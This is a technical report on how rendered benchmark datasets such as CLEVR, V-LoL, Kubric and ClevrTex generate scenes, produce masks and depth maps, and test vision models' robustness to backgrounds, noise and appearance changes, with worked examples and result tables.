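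The work is also easy to divide among machines, because no image depends on any other. The CLEVR script lets each machine start numbering its images at a different point, so that no two files have the same name when the images are combined. At 4 seconds each, the million scenes for *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* would take about 46 days on one GPU and about 11 hours on 100.

### Which scenes never appear

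The margins meant to make "left" and "behind" unambiguous exclude more arrangements than the minimum gap that stops objects from overlapping. If the script drew two positions at random and applied only the 0.25 minimum gap, it would reject about 7% of pairs of small objects and 18% of pairs of large ones. If it applied only the margins, it would reject about 23% of pairs, whatever the objects' sizes.

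Each object keeps later objects out of two strips of ground, each 0.8 units wide. One strip runs across the camera's view and the other runs away from the camera. The area is only about 8.5 units across in either direction, so by the time the script places a tenth object, much of the ground is unavailable.

As a result, some ordinary arrangements never occur in CLEVR. Objects can't stand in a row facing the camera, because they would all be at the same depth, and they can't form a straight line leading away from it. They also never lean on each other or sit in stacks.

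The rules also slightly change the mix of objects, in a way that the list of attributes and their probabilities would not show. The script chooses the number of objects first and keeps it when it restarts, so scenes with ten objects are as common as scenes with three. But it chooses new sizes after every restart. Ten large objects are harder to fit than ten small ones, so the crowded scenes in the dataset should contain more small objects than an even split would give.

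The viewpoint hardly varies, because by default the script shifts the camera by at most 0.5 units along each axis. The camera is about 11 units from the middle of the scene, so the viewing angle changes by less than 5 degrees. *NeRF-VAE*, a model that learns 3D structure from images, needed more varied views, so its version of CLEVR shifts the camera's angle around the scene by up to 40 degrees and its elevation by up to 45.

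Most of these exclusions make sense for CLEVR's original purpose, because a nearly invisible sphere would test a model's perception more than its reasoning. But they limit what a high score means. A model that correctly answers every CLEVR question about "behind" has shown that it can judge depth when objects stand apart and are at least partly visible from a familiar angle. It may still fail when one object touches another or hides most of it.

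*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* separates objects more strictly than CLEVR, with rules that prevent them from overlapping in the image as well as on the ground. This suits a study of whether a model has learned the concept "yellow", but it makes the images even less useful for testing how the model handles clutter.

### Making difficult scenes on purpose

To produce touching or hidden objects, a generator usually has to be written to place them that way. Dropping the rules against such placements would not be enough, because two randomly placed objects almost never touch exactly.

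*CueClash* (2026) deliberately constructs scenes to test how well leading vision-language models judge 3D relations. To make two objects touch, its generator starts with one position where they overlap and another where there is a gap, then repeatedly halves the interval between those positions until the surfaces just meet. It can also place a third object in front of the point of contact, so that a model can't see directly whether the two are touching. Another scene puts a tall object between two short ones, and a similar scene moves the middle object out of line.

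The generator has three levels of occlusion, defined by the most hidden object in the scene. That object is at most 45% hidden at the low level, 10–60% at the medium level and 20–65% at the high level. Any object mentioned in a question must be at least half visible. Researchers can therefore compare a model's scores across levels, whereas in CLEVR the amount of occlusion is a side effect of random placement.

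*SeeThrough3D* (2026) uses Blender scenes to train an image generator to handle objects that block each other. It places up to four objects in each scene at random. Its filter is almost the reverse of CLEVR's. It discards a scene if every object is more than 70% visible, because too little is hidden to be useful, or if any object is less than 30% visible. The 39 object models came from online collections and faced different directions, so the researchers rotated each one by hand so that they all faced the same way.

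### Trains built from parts

In V-LoL, a train's description already determines where everything goes, so Helff and colleagues don't need random positions. The first car is behind the locomotive, the second is behind the first, and each load belongs to a particular car.

The user chooses how the train should look and picks one of four background scenes. The generator then builds the train from parts that match its description. For a short red car with railings, a peaked roof, two axles and one barrel, it combines the corresponding body, walls, roof, wheels and load, and colors the body red. It places the train in the foreground of the chosen scene, and Blender renders the image.

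The same description can also produce a simpler train made of blocks. Five solids, such as a cylinder or a hemisphere, replace the five roof options as the shape of the car. A black top or bottom replaces the type of wall and the number of axles, and the loads become spheres, cones and other plain shapes. The rule for "eastbound" still works because it refers to entries in the description, not to what the renderer draws for them.

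Because V-LoL builds scenes this way, its objects touch each other, unlike those in CLEVR, with loads sitting in cars and roofs sitting on walls. But V-LoL's layout is more uniform, with one train in every image and its cars always in a line. A model can learn where to look for the second car, which it could not do for a second cube placed at random.

### Adding physics and scanned objects

*Kubric* (2022) describes a more general tool for making rendered datasets. It is a Python framework that connects Blender to PyBullet, a program that simulates how solid objects move and collide. When a user adds an object, Kubric creates a copy in each program. For example, if the user places eight objects at random above a floor, PyBullet calculates how they fall, bounce and come to rest, and Blender renders the result as an image or a video.

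When Kubric places objects by simulating their physics, they can end up touching, leaning or lying on their sides without anyone designing those arrangements. Kubric has to read their final positions from the simulation before a program can compute the relations between them. CLEVR's script, by contrast, settles the relations before it renders anything. A generator that uses simulation also has to check for ambiguous questions afterwards, because it can't keep a margin between objects that are free to roll.

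Kubric can also use 3D scans of real household items, such as shoes and toys, in place of cubes and spheres. The scans look more lifelike but are harder to describe in symbols. Apart from position and rotation, CLEVR's objects differ only in ways its vocabulary can name. A scanned shoe has laces, a logo and several colors, so "What color is the shoe?" may have no single correct answer. The renderer still records exactly which model it placed and where, but someone has to decide which words describe it.

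Scenes like these also take more computing power to render, especially as videos. *Kubric* can spread a job across thousands of machines, and its developers used it to make 11 datasets for different purposes. Besides the picture, the same Blender scene can supply other data, such as the distance from the camera to every visible surface.

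## Producing masks, bounding boxes and depth maps

CLEVR's script renders a flat-color picture to check that objects are visible, then deletes it. A little more code can turn that picture into masks, each of which is the set of pixels belonging to one object. An object's bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that encloses its mask.

### One flat color per object

1. Give each object a color that no other object has, and record which color belongs to which object.
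2. Switch off lighting and shading, so that each object has exactly the same color all over.
3. Render the scene again from the same camera.
4. Look up the color of each pixel to find out which object it belongs to.

These colors are unrelated to those in the real image, so two gray objects might become pink and yellow. Shading must be turned off because it would give a pink cube a light side and a dark side, and a program that matches exact colors would treat the two sides as different objects.

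*CLEVR Image Generation* describes this method only as a visibility check, which doesn't require matching each color to its object. In *RICO*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used the same method to make masks for five rendered rooms. They set each object's surface to a fixed value and rendered all 200 views of each room a second time.

Suppose a gray cube stands partly behind a tall gray cylinder, in an image only 7 pixels wide and 6 high. In the flat-color version, P (pink) marks the cube and Y (yellow) marks the cylinder:

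```
column   0 1 2 3 4 5 6
row 0    . . . Y Y . .
row 1    . P P Y Y . .
row 2    . P P Y Y . .
row 3    . P P Y Y . .
row 4    . P P Y Y . .
row 5    . . . Y Y . .
```

The cube's mask is the 8 pixels marked P. A program usually stores it as an image of the same size, with one value for those pixels and 0 everywhere else. The pixels span columns 1 to 2 and rows 1 to 4, so the bounding box is 2 pixels wide and 4 high. The cylinder's mask has 12 pixels, and its bounding box is 2 by 6.

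### Visible masks and full-shape masks

These are visible masks, which leave out any hidden part of an object. A full-shape mask (often called an amodal mask) covers every pixel the object would fill if nothing stood in front of it. To make one, the generator hides all the other objects and renders the scene again, which adds one quick render per object.

Suppose the cube on its own would fill columns 1 to 4:

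| Mask of the cube | Pixels | Bounding box |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 8 | 2 × 4 |
| Full-shape | 16 | 4 × 4 |

Dividing 8 by 16 shows that the cube is half hidden. A generator needs both counts if it sets its visibility threshold as a fraction of each object.

If the cylinder moves one column to the left, the cube is visible on both sides of it, in columns 1 and 4. The cube still has 8 visible pixels, but its visible box is now 4 × 4, and the cylinder fills half of it. A box alone therefore gives little idea of how much of an object is visible.

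The choice of box can also change an answer. *CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) turns CLEVR's questions into referring expressions, phrases such as "the cyan cubes" that pick out objects. The model has to return a mask or a box instead of a word, and only the visible part of each object counts as correct. Some expressions call an object "partially visible", which means that objects in front of it occupy more than 20% of its bounding box, or "fully visible", which means that they occupy none of it. The generator avoids both terms if any object in the scene falls in between.

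The definition doesn't specify which box to use. In the original grid, the cylinder fills half of the box around the cube's full shape, so the cube counts as partially visible. But the cylinder fills none of the box around the cube's visible part, so with that box the cube would count as fully visible even though half of it is hidden.

Full-shape annotations matter most for models that reconstruct objects in 3D. Li and colleagues designed RICO to fill in parts of a room that no camera sees, such as the back of a sofa against a wall. They scored it from 0 to 1 by how closely its surfaces matched the true ones. On rendered rooms, where they knew each object's complete shape, RICO scored 0.817 and a strengthened version of an earlier method scored 0.085, which rose to 0.681 when they removed everything it had placed outside the room. On seven real rooms, the scores were 0.624 and 0.567. These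 aren't directly comparable with the rendered-room scores, because they cover whole rooms instead of single objects. They also don't measure how well either method recovered hidden surfaces, because the ground truth covered only visible ones.

### Object index and depth passes

Current versions of Blender can produce this information during the main render, without a second flat-color picture. They do it with passes, which are extra images that store something other than the final color. Blender's *Passes*, a page of the software's manual, describes the two that matter most here:

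| | Object index pass | Depth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Value in each pixel | The number that the user gave to the object there | The distance to the nearest visible surface |
| Rendering engines | Cycles, the ray tracer used for CLEVR | Cycles and two faster engines, EEVEE and Workbench |
| Use | Masks and boxes | Depth maps, and finding which object is in front |

If the cube is object 1 and the cylinder is object 2, the index pass for the small grid has a 1 wherever the grid has a P and a 2 wherever it has a Y. The depth pass might have 12 and 9 in the same places. Depth may not show where one object ends and another begins, because two objects side by side can be equally far away. The index pass separates them, but it doesn't show which is closer.

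"Distance" in a depth map can mean either the length of the straight line from the camera to the surface or only the part of that length along the camera's viewing direction. The two are equal at the center of the image. With CLEVR's lens, they differ by about 10% at the left and right edges, so converting the depth map back into 3D positions with the wrong definition puts objects in the wrong place.

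Blender doesn't smooth edges in the object index or depth pass. In a normal image, pixels on the boundary between two objects blend their colors, which looks natural. With blended indices, a pixel split evenly between objects 2 and 4 would get index 3 and appear to belong to a different object. Blending depths of 9 and 12 would give 10.5, where there may be no surface.

Blender also supports Cryptomatte, which is useful when it matters how objects blend within a pixel. The format records several objects per pixel, ordered by how much each contributes to the pixel's color. It can handle transparent objects and motion blur, which a single number per pixel can't represent.

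### What each dataset provides

The original CLEVR release has no masks, although its rendering script made a flat-color image of every scene. The release lists each object's attributes, rotation, 3D position and pixel coordinates. Those coordinates mark where the object's center falls in the image, so if another object hides the center, the pixel there belongs to the object in front.

Kabra, Burgess and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Datasets*, adapted CLEVR's script to save masks. They generated new scenes, so the masks don't fit CLEVR's images, and they left out the questions. In *CLEVR-Ref+ Dataset Generation*, Liu and colleagues describe code that rebuilds each CLEVR scene from its original scene file and renders it again. The new shadows are probably slightly different, since the file leaves out the lights.

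Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021), in *CLEVRTEX*, made CLEVR-like scenes with 60 detailed materials, including brick, fabric and forest floor. Their dataset, ClevrTex, has the widest range of maps:

| Dataset | Masks and boxes | Other annotations |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | None | Attributes, rotation, 3D and pixel coordinates |
| CLEVR (with masks) | A mask for each object | The same as CLEVR |
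| CLEVR-Ref+ | Masks and boxes for the objects in each expression | The correct objects at every step of the program |
| V-LoL | A mask and a box for each attribute of each car | 3D centers, depth map |
| ClevrTex | A mask for each object | Depth, normal, albedo and shadow maps, materials, 3D and pixel coordinates |

A normal map stores the direction that each visible surface faces, and an albedo map stores the surface's own color without any lighting.

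The "visibility" entry in the files from Kabra and colleagues is easy to misread. Every image has the same number of object slots, and the entry marks which ones are in use. It doesn't record occlusion, so using it to filter out hidden objects would remove only the empty slots.

For V-LoL, Helff and colleagues annotated attributes instead of whole objects, which is unusual. A researcher can look up which pixels show the second car's roof and check whether a model uses them. This works less well for attributes that aren't separate parts, such as a car's length, and a missing roof has no pixels.

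### Edges, shadows and uneven surfaces

Edge smoothing causes the same problem in a flat-color picture as in an index pass. If one object is pink and its neighbor is yellow, a blended pixel between them matches neither and could match a third object. CLEVR's script turns smoothing off for this render, so each edge pixel is assigned to one object, even where the real image shows a mixture. The errors are small, but a small sphere in the middle of a default-size image is only about 22 pixels across, so a large share of its pixels are on or next to the edge.

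An object's mask doesn't include its shadow, which is labeled as part of the ground. The reflection of a red cube in a metal sphere is labeled as part of the sphere. This correctly records which surface fills each pixel, but shadows and reflections are also evidence about the objects that produce them. A person might use a mostly hidden cube's shadow to work out where the cube stands. If a researcher counts only the pixels inside the cube's mask as relevant, a model that uses the shadow will appear to rely on the wrong part of the image.

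ClevrTex's materials raise a different problem because they change the shape of the objects, pushing parts of the surface outward or opening holes in it. In Blender this displacement is part of the material, so replacing the material with a flat color would also remove the bumps and holes. The mask would show a smooth sphere where the image shows a rough one. An index pass avoids this because it comes from the same render as the image.

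Holes made with transparency show up in masks and depth maps only if Blender's opacity threshold for the index and depth passes is above zero. At zero, Blender records the first surface a ray hits, however transparent it is, so a wire mesh drawn as a partly transparent sheet would get a solid mask. With a higher threshold, Blender skips the transparent parts and records what is behind them.

V-LoL's fisheye scene bends straight lines, so a box calculated from the train's 3D corners with the usual perspective formula would be in the wrong place. A mask rendered through the same lens stays accurate because it bends with the image. If someone distorts the finished image instead, they have to distort the mask the same way, giving each pixel the nearest object number rather than an average of several.

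### True of the scene, or visible in the image

A mask can match the symbolic scene perfectly even though a careful viewer may not be able to recover it from the image. For example, CLEVR's visibility check accepts a large gray cylinder that is 87% hidden. The scene file correctly lists a cylinder, but a viewer might see only a gray strip that could equally be part of a cube. A mask of the cylinder's full shape would be just as accurate as the scene file, but nobody could draw it from the image.

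Processing an image after rendering can widen this gap. Karazija and colleagues crop ClevrTex images to the central square before giving them to models, which cuts some objects off at the edge. The original list of objects describes the full scene, so it no longer matches the image the model receives.

The human study by Johnson and colleagues, in which the majority answer of three online workers matched the stored one 92.6% of the time, gives some evidence about how often the two senses come apart. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, break the score down by type of question and compare it with a neural network that they trained on CLEVR:

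| Type of question | People | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Does such an object exist? | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| What size, color, material or shape? | 94–97% | 97–99% |
| How many? | 86.7% | 92.7% |
| Are there more of these than those? | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| Are there fewer? | 87.0% | 99.0% |
| Are there equal numbers? | 79.0% | 98.0% |
| All questions | 92.6% | 96.9% |

People did worst when they had to count. To be sure whether two groups are the same size, a person has to count both correctly. If each count is right 86.7% of the time, both are right about 75% of the time. Some wrong counts still lead to the right answer, so a score of 79% on these questions is roughly what ordinary miscounting would produce.

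These figures can't show whether people miscounted because they were careless or because some objects were hard to see. But the network in the table got 98% of the "equal" questions right from the images, and the later system of Yi and colleagues got 99.8% of all CLEVR questions right. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but a system that has learned CLEVR's definitions from a very large number of examples must be able to recover nearly all of the stored answers from the pixels. Most of the human errors were therefore probably slips, or came from understanding a word such as "behind" differently from CLEVR.

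The 92.6% human score is also a poor estimate of the highest possible score. A model that gets 95% has done better than a vote among three online workers but has still missed many questions that can be answered from the image. The score is also weak evidence of how well people would do on other datasets, so a generator that allows more occlusion needs its own human study.

### Scoring a mask

The usual score for a predicted mask is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and true masks divided by the number in at least one of them. A perfect match scores 1, and masks that don't overlap score 0. Mean IoU is the average over all the objects in an image. Karazija and colleagues also include the background.

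Suppose a model gets the small grid almost right but extends the cube one column too far, into column 3. It assigns the cube 4 pixels that belong to the cylinder.

| Region | True pixels | Predicted pixels | In both | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Cylinder | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Background | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 1.00 |

The mean IoU is 0.78, although the model labeled 38 of the 42 pixels (90%) correctly. The share of correct pixels is even more misleading in a real CLEVR image, which is mostly background. If a default-size image contains three small spheres and three large ones, a model that labels everything as background gets about 92% of the pixels right, but its mean IoU is only about 0.13 because it scores 0 on all six spheres.

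The same boundary error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. A predicted mask that is one pixel too wide all the way around scores about 0.92 for a large sphere in the middle of the image but only 0.84 for a small one. Some of the difference between two models' IoU scores can therefore come from how they treat edge pixels.

Models that learn to segment images without labels output regions without object names, so evaluators have to match regions to objects before comparing them. Karazija and colleagues use an algorithm that pairs each true mask with one predicted region to maximize total overlap.

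Many earlier studies used the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether pairs of pixels grouped together in the true masks are also grouped together in the predicted masks. They usually calculated it only for pixels on objects, so including a wide strip of background with each object did not lower a model's score. One method that Karazija and colleagues tested on CLEVR scored 89.5% on this index but 48.7% on mean IoU.

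### Checking which object an answer is about

Masks are also useful for training parsers, the networks that turn an image back into a symbolic scene. Helff and colleagues trained one this way for V-LoL. For testing reasoning, masks are most important for showing which object a model's answer refers to. In the three-object scene from the start of the report, both cubes are brown, so the answer "brown" doesn't show which cube the model chose. If the model has to mark "the cube behind the cylinder" instead, picking the wrong cube counts as an error.

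CLEVR-Ref+ also makes it possible to check a model's intermediate steps. Each referring expression has a functional program, and running it on the symbolic scene gives the correct set of objects after every operation. For photographs, people would have to annotate every step.

Liu and colleagues used this to examine a network built from small modules, one for each operation in the program, with a final module that turns the result into a mask. Given the correct programs, it reached an IoU of 0.816, compared with 0.561 for an existing model. When they attached the trained final module to earlier steps, it produced clear masks there too, so they could inspect the network's intermediate results one operation at a time. The network could also return an empty mask when nothing fit the description, even though every expression in its training data referred to at least one object. This is good evidence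 that it had learned to do more than pick the most likely object in the scene.

The technique needs a separate module for each operation, which a typical vision-language model doesn't have. Researchers can instead ask such a model for a bounding box with its answer and compare it with the true one. A wrong box is a reason to doubt the answer, but a correct box is weaker evidence, because the model may have found the object and still reached its answer in some other way.

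## Varying backgrounds, distortion and noise

A generator can render the same symbolic scene on a gray floor, on sand or through a lens that bends straight lines without changing the number of cubes. A nuisance factor is a property of the image, such as its background or lighting, that does not change the correct answer. Nuisance factors depend on the question, so color is one for "How many cubes are there?" but not for "What color is the cube?"

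Researchers change nuisance factors on purpose to see whether a model still answers correctly. They often call this testing for robustness to noise, but they use "noise" for at least four different things:

| Kind of noise | Example | Changes the image? | Changes the recorded answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded pixels | Speckle, blur or low resolution | Yes | No |
| Visual clutter | Patterned ground behind a train | Yes | No |
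| Wrong training labels | An eastbound train labeled "westbound" | No | Yes |
| Errors of a perception module | A network lists a blue car as gray | No | No |

Only degraded pixels and clutter are nuisance factors. Errors in the scene description are a different kind of noise, which occurs when a system has separate parts for seeing and reasoning and the first passes a wrong description to the second.

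Helff and colleagues use "noise" in three of these senses in describing V-LoL, their dataset of rendered trains. Its background scenes have different levels of noise, one experiment adds label noise, and they blame "perception noise" for the failure of a system built around Popper, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Popper could learn V-LoL's complex rule from correct descriptions of the trains, but its runs failed when a neural network supplied the descriptions, even though that network was about 99% accurate. If this means that the network got 99% of individual attributes right, about a quarter of four-car trains, which have 28 attributes each, would have at least one mistake in their description (1 − 0.99²⁸).

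Researchers can remove this kind of noise by supplying the correct symbols or masks. *EditCLEVR* (2026), for example, compares models that have to find the objects themselves with models that receive the true masks.

### Hard backgrounds and unfamiliar ones

A model may score lower on images with a desert background because sand makes the train harder to see, or because the model has never seen a desert. Training and testing it on desert images measures only the first effect, while training it on a plain background and testing it on desert images measures both. The difference between the two scores is therefore how much the score drops because the background is unfamiliar.

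Helff and colleagues ran both tests on V-LoL's four scenes (a plain base scene, a desert, a desert with sky and a fisheye scene). They took three image classifiers pretrained on photographs (ResNet, EfficientNet and a Vision Transformer) and trained them further to label trains as eastbound or westbound under the Theory X rule. Half the trains are eastbound, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows accuracy after training on 8,000 images. The first number in each pair is for a model trained on that row's scene, and the second is for one trained on the base scene.

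| Test scene | ResNet | EfficientNet | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Desert | 99.3% / 83.1% | 99.7% / 60.9% | 92.4% / 89.7% |
| Desert with sky | 98.8% / 83.1% | 99.5% / 55.9% | 93.0% / 80.0% |
| Fisheye | 99.0% / 76.9% | 99.5% / 56.3% | 92.7% / 73.5% |

The harder scenes barely lower the scores of ResNet and EfficientNet once the models have trained on them. When they haven't, nearly the whole drop comes from unfamiliarity, which lowers ResNet's score by 16 to 22 points and EfficientNet's by 39 to 44. The Vision Transformer loses 4 to 5 points on the harder scenes even when it trains on them. On the desert scene, unfamiliarity lowers its score by only another 2.7 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

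The ranking of the models also changes. EfficientNet is the best of the three on every scene it was trained on but the worst on every new one, so choosing a model by its score on familiar backgrounds would select the one that performs worst on new backgrounds.

In Helff and colleagues' table, only EfficientNet falls to levels "akin to random guessing" on unseen scenes, though they write that all three models do. The Vision Transformer still scores 89.7% in an unfamiliar desert.

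Training EfficientNet on more images of one background did little to improve its score on another. On the unseen desert, it scored 52.1% after training on 100 base-scene images, 52.7% after 1,000 and 60.9% after 8,000. When it trained on the same numbers of desert images, it scored 73.2%, 90.1% and 99.7%. It may have learned to rely on features of the base scene that have nothing to do with trains, and more images of that scene would not correct this.

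Helff and colleagues did not test transfer in the other direction, from a complicated scene to the base scene. Their models were fairly small networks trained for this one task, so the size of these drops is a poor predictor of how a current vision-language model would do.

### Wrong training labels

V-LoL computes its labels from a rule, so they are correct unless someone changes them. In the label-noise experiment, Helff and colleagues flipped a chosen share of the training labels to mimic annotation errors. The images stayed the same, so any drop in accuracy came from how the systems learned, not from perception.

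Every system got worse. The image classifiers all declined by similar amounts, slightly less than the systems that learn explicit rules. Among the rule learners, αILP, which adjusts its rules gradually, as neural networks adjust their weights, held up best on Theory X. Aleph, an older program, did best on the numerical and complex rules but still lost a lot of accuracy. Popper's accuracy fell close to chance, and many of its runs failed.

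Wrong labels are a particular problem for a program that searches for an exact rule. If 100 of 1,000 training labels are wrong, even the true rule will disagree with 100 labels. A program that must fit every example has to reject the true rule or add special cases to it. Helff and colleagues set Aleph to accept a partial rule if at least 60% of the trains the rule picked out were labelled "eastbound", which may be why Aleph handled the wrong labels better than Popper.

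The test labels have to stay correct in an experiment like this, because if someone flipped 10% of them too, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 90%.

### Degraded pixels

A researcher can degrade a rendered image by adding random noise, blurring it, compressing it or shrinking it. The stored answers don't change, but the image may no longer contain the information needed to work them out. How far an image can be degraded before a question becomes unanswerable depends on the question.

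Suppose speckle adds a random error of about 30 to each pixel value in a CLEVR image, on a scale from 0 to 255. A small sphere in the middle of a default-size image covers about 380 pixels. If the errors are independent, averaging over the sphere reduces the error to about 30/√380 ≈ 1.5. CLEVR's red and gray differ by 86 in the red channel, so the sphere's color can still be recovered easily. A model that gets the color right without speckle but wrong with it is probably failing because speckled images are unfamiliar, and training it on some should help.

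Shrinking the image is worse for questions about position. At the default size, as few as 6 pixels can separate an object "behind" another from one "in front". Halving the resolution reduces this to 3, and a blur a few pixels wide could hide the difference completely, in which case training could not recover it. A single score for all questions would mix these cases, so it makes sense to report color and position separately. It also makes sense to check that people can still answer from the degraded images.

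Rendering with fewer samples per pixel also produces speckle, but unevenly, because some surfaces and shadows need more light rays than others to look smooth.

### Changing only the appearance

*Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) varies render resolution and other properties while keeping the content of each image fixed. Each image shows a set of blue points and a set of red points in the same pattern, but the red set may have moved, rotated or changed in size. A typical question asks which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones. The images are flat plots, not 3D scenes like CLEVR's. As in CLEVR, a program computes the answers from the coordinates, so it can redraw the same points in a different style without changing the answer.

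Gazak and colleagues ran the appearance tests on four open vision-language models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. Without extra training, these models scored little better than chance on Sophon. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions in one set. A model that always gives the same answer is unaffected by the background only because it isn't using the image, so the appearance tests don't show whether these models are robust without extra training.

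The questions are answerable. Three leading models from earlier in 2026 scored 77–83%, and untrained people scored 84–94% on seven of the eight question types that Gazak and colleagues scored for accuracy. Geometry doesn't seem to be the open models' main problem either, since LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on one set of direction questions rose from 41% to 85% when it received the coordinates as text.

Gazak and colleagues then trained part of each open model's language network on 1,000 Sophon examples in the standard style, and repeated the appearance tests without further training:

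| Change from the standard images | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 79% | 97% | 98% |
| Green and orange points | 65% | 56% | 72% | 84% |
| Purple and orange points | 70% | 68% | 86% | 78% |
| Roles of red and blue swapped | 69% | 62% | 95% | 77% |
| Triangular markers | 91% | 80% | 86% | 96% |
| Sparser dots | 89% | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| No grid | 93% | 66% | 97% | 97% |
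| Black background | 92% | 77% | 94% | 98% |
| Half the resolution | 85% | 81% | 96% | 98% |

Color had the largest effect. New palettes lowered the models' scores by 11 to 30 points, and swapping the roles of red and blue lowered three models' scores by 17 to 26. These changes would not affect a model that had learned only the geometry of the points in the image. The models still did better than chance with new colors, so they had learned some geometry, but their answers also depended on the colors in the training images.

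Gazak and colleagues conclude that the trained models are mostly insensitive to the other changes. This holds for the black background, which never lowered a score by more than 3 points. But that change only swaps one plain background for another, so it is a much milder test than V-LoL's desert. Gazak and colleagues also call resolution a "non-factor", although LLaVA-OneVision lost 10 points when the resolution was halved. Sparser dots lowered the scores of three of the models by 6 to 9 points. Each score comes from about 450 images, so drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

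The number of points is a nuisance factor by definition, because it doesn't change the correct answer, but it can change how much evidence the image contains. With one point in each set, the trained models could still tell up from down 84–97% of the time, but their accuracy on changes in size was only 55–71%. With 30 points, accuracy on size rose to 87–95%. Removing points to test robustness would therefore make the size task harder while leaving the up-down task almost unchanged.

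### Textured scenes in ClevrTex

In 2021, Karazija and colleagues built ClevrTex, which uses 60 detailed materials, to test whether a model can divide an image into objects without having seen any masks during training. Models of the time did this well on CLEVR, but Karazija and colleagues suspected that the models were mostly grouping pixels of the same color. This method relies on each object having one color, so it fails on materials such as brick.

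The main dataset has 50,000 images, with random materials on both the objects and the background. Several other versions isolate particular difficulties:

| Version | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|
| PlainBG | Random materials | Plain |
| VarBG | Plain colors | Random materials |
| GrassBG | Random materials | The same mossy grass in every image |
| Camo | One material for the whole image | The same material as the objects |
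| OOD | 25 new materials and four new shapes | 25 new materials |

All ten models that Karazija and colleagues first tested had a lower mean IoU on ClevrTex than on CLEVR. GNM, which looks for objects in small patches of the image, did best but still fell from 59.9% to 42.3%. SPAIR*, a modified version of another patch-based model, fell from 66.0%, the best score on CLEVR, to 0. It labeled everything as background. (A score of exactly 0 is odd, because mean IoU should give some credit for the background, but the model clearly found no objects.)

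These models learn by reconstructing the image from its parts. GNM's reconstruction error on ClevrTex was unusually high, more than twice that of MONet, a model that assigns each pixel to an object and reached a mean IoU of only 19.8%. Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring texture details may make objects easier to find.

Some of the low scores also reflected settings chosen for simpler images. The score of one model, eMORL, rose from 12.6% to 30.2% after its developers adapted their code to ClevrTex.

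The Camo images, in which only shadows, lighting and perspective reveal the objects, were the hardest for the better models. GNM, trained on the main dataset, scored 17.6% on them. Models that had worked to some extent on ClevrTex tended to separate light areas from dark ones instead of finding objects.

New materials and shapes had a much smaller effect. GNM scored 40.8% on the OOD images, only 1.5 points below its score on the main dataset, whereas an unseen background in V-LoL lowered ResNet's score by at least 16 points. One likely reason is that GNM was trained on 60 materials in random combinations, while ResNet was trained on a single background, which didn't teach it to ignore backgrounds. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure, and GNM's score was already low on the main dataset.

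Newer models do considerably better. The highest score found so far is 62.4%, for DIAS in *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025). DIAS was tested on the OOD images, so the fair comparison is with GNM's 40.8%. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) compares six recent methods, which score between 43.3% and 61.9%.

All of these methods start from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, while the models Karazija and colleagues tested learned from ClevrTex alone. The improvement is therefore partly due to DINOv2. The methods process images in patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so rough outlines probably explain some of the remaining errors.

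Progress on ClevrTex doesn't always carry over to photographs. Tao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?*, changed how a recent model, SmoothSA, trains. During training, the model fills in hidden patches of the image. Choosing those patches by the model's own attention instead of at random lowered its mean IoU on ClevrTex from 58.4% to 53.0%, but raised its scores on two collections of photographs by 4.1 and 5.6 points.

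Karazija and colleagues saved the symbolic scenes for ClevrTex, which made it possible to ask questions about its images. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tests models on such questions and includes a baseline that receives only the question.

### Finding out which change did the damage

When several things change at once, a drop in the score doesn't show which of them caused it. Suppose a model scores 99% on trains on plain ground seen through a normal lens, and 77% on trains in a desert seen through a fisheye lens. These numbers are invented, but three quite different explanations would fit them:

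| Explanation | Plain, normal lens | Desert, normal lens | Plain, fisheye lens | Desert, fisheye lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The desert does the damage | 99% | 77% | 99% | 77% |
| The lens does the damage | 99% | 99% | 77% | 77% |
| Only the combination does | 99% | 98% | 98% | 77% |

A researcher who tests only the first and last combinations cannot tell these explanations apart. V-LoL's scenes have this problem because they differ in texture, distortion and noise at the same time. ResNet and the Vision Transformer did worst on the unseen fisheye scene, but that doesn't prove the bent lines caused the poor results.

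The solution is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. With two factors that each have two settings, this means four scores. They give the effect of each factor alone and also the interaction, which is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

interaction = both changed − only the first changed − only the second changed + neither changed

In the last row of the table, the interaction is 77 − 98 − 98 + 99 = −20. Together, the two changes lower the score by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects. If the effects added up, the interaction would be 0.

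CLEVR, ClevrTex and two of its variants come close to a real example. These are the mean IoU scores of three of the models that Karazija and colleagues tested:

| Model | Neither textured | Only objects textured | Only background textured | Both textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 59.9% | 26.5% | 49.8% | 42.3% |
| IODINE | 45.1% | 23.8% | 39.9% | 29.2% |
| MarioNette | 56.8% | 10.2% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

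GNM's score drops from 59.9% to 42.3% when both the objects and the background are textured, but it drops further, to 26.5%, when only the objects are. A textured background therefore raises GNM's score by almost 16 points if the objects are textured, while lowering it by 10 points if they are plain. IODINE shows the same pattern more weakly. For MarioNette, which builds images from a small dictionary of picture elements, either kind of texture alone ruins the result, and adding the other makes no real difference.

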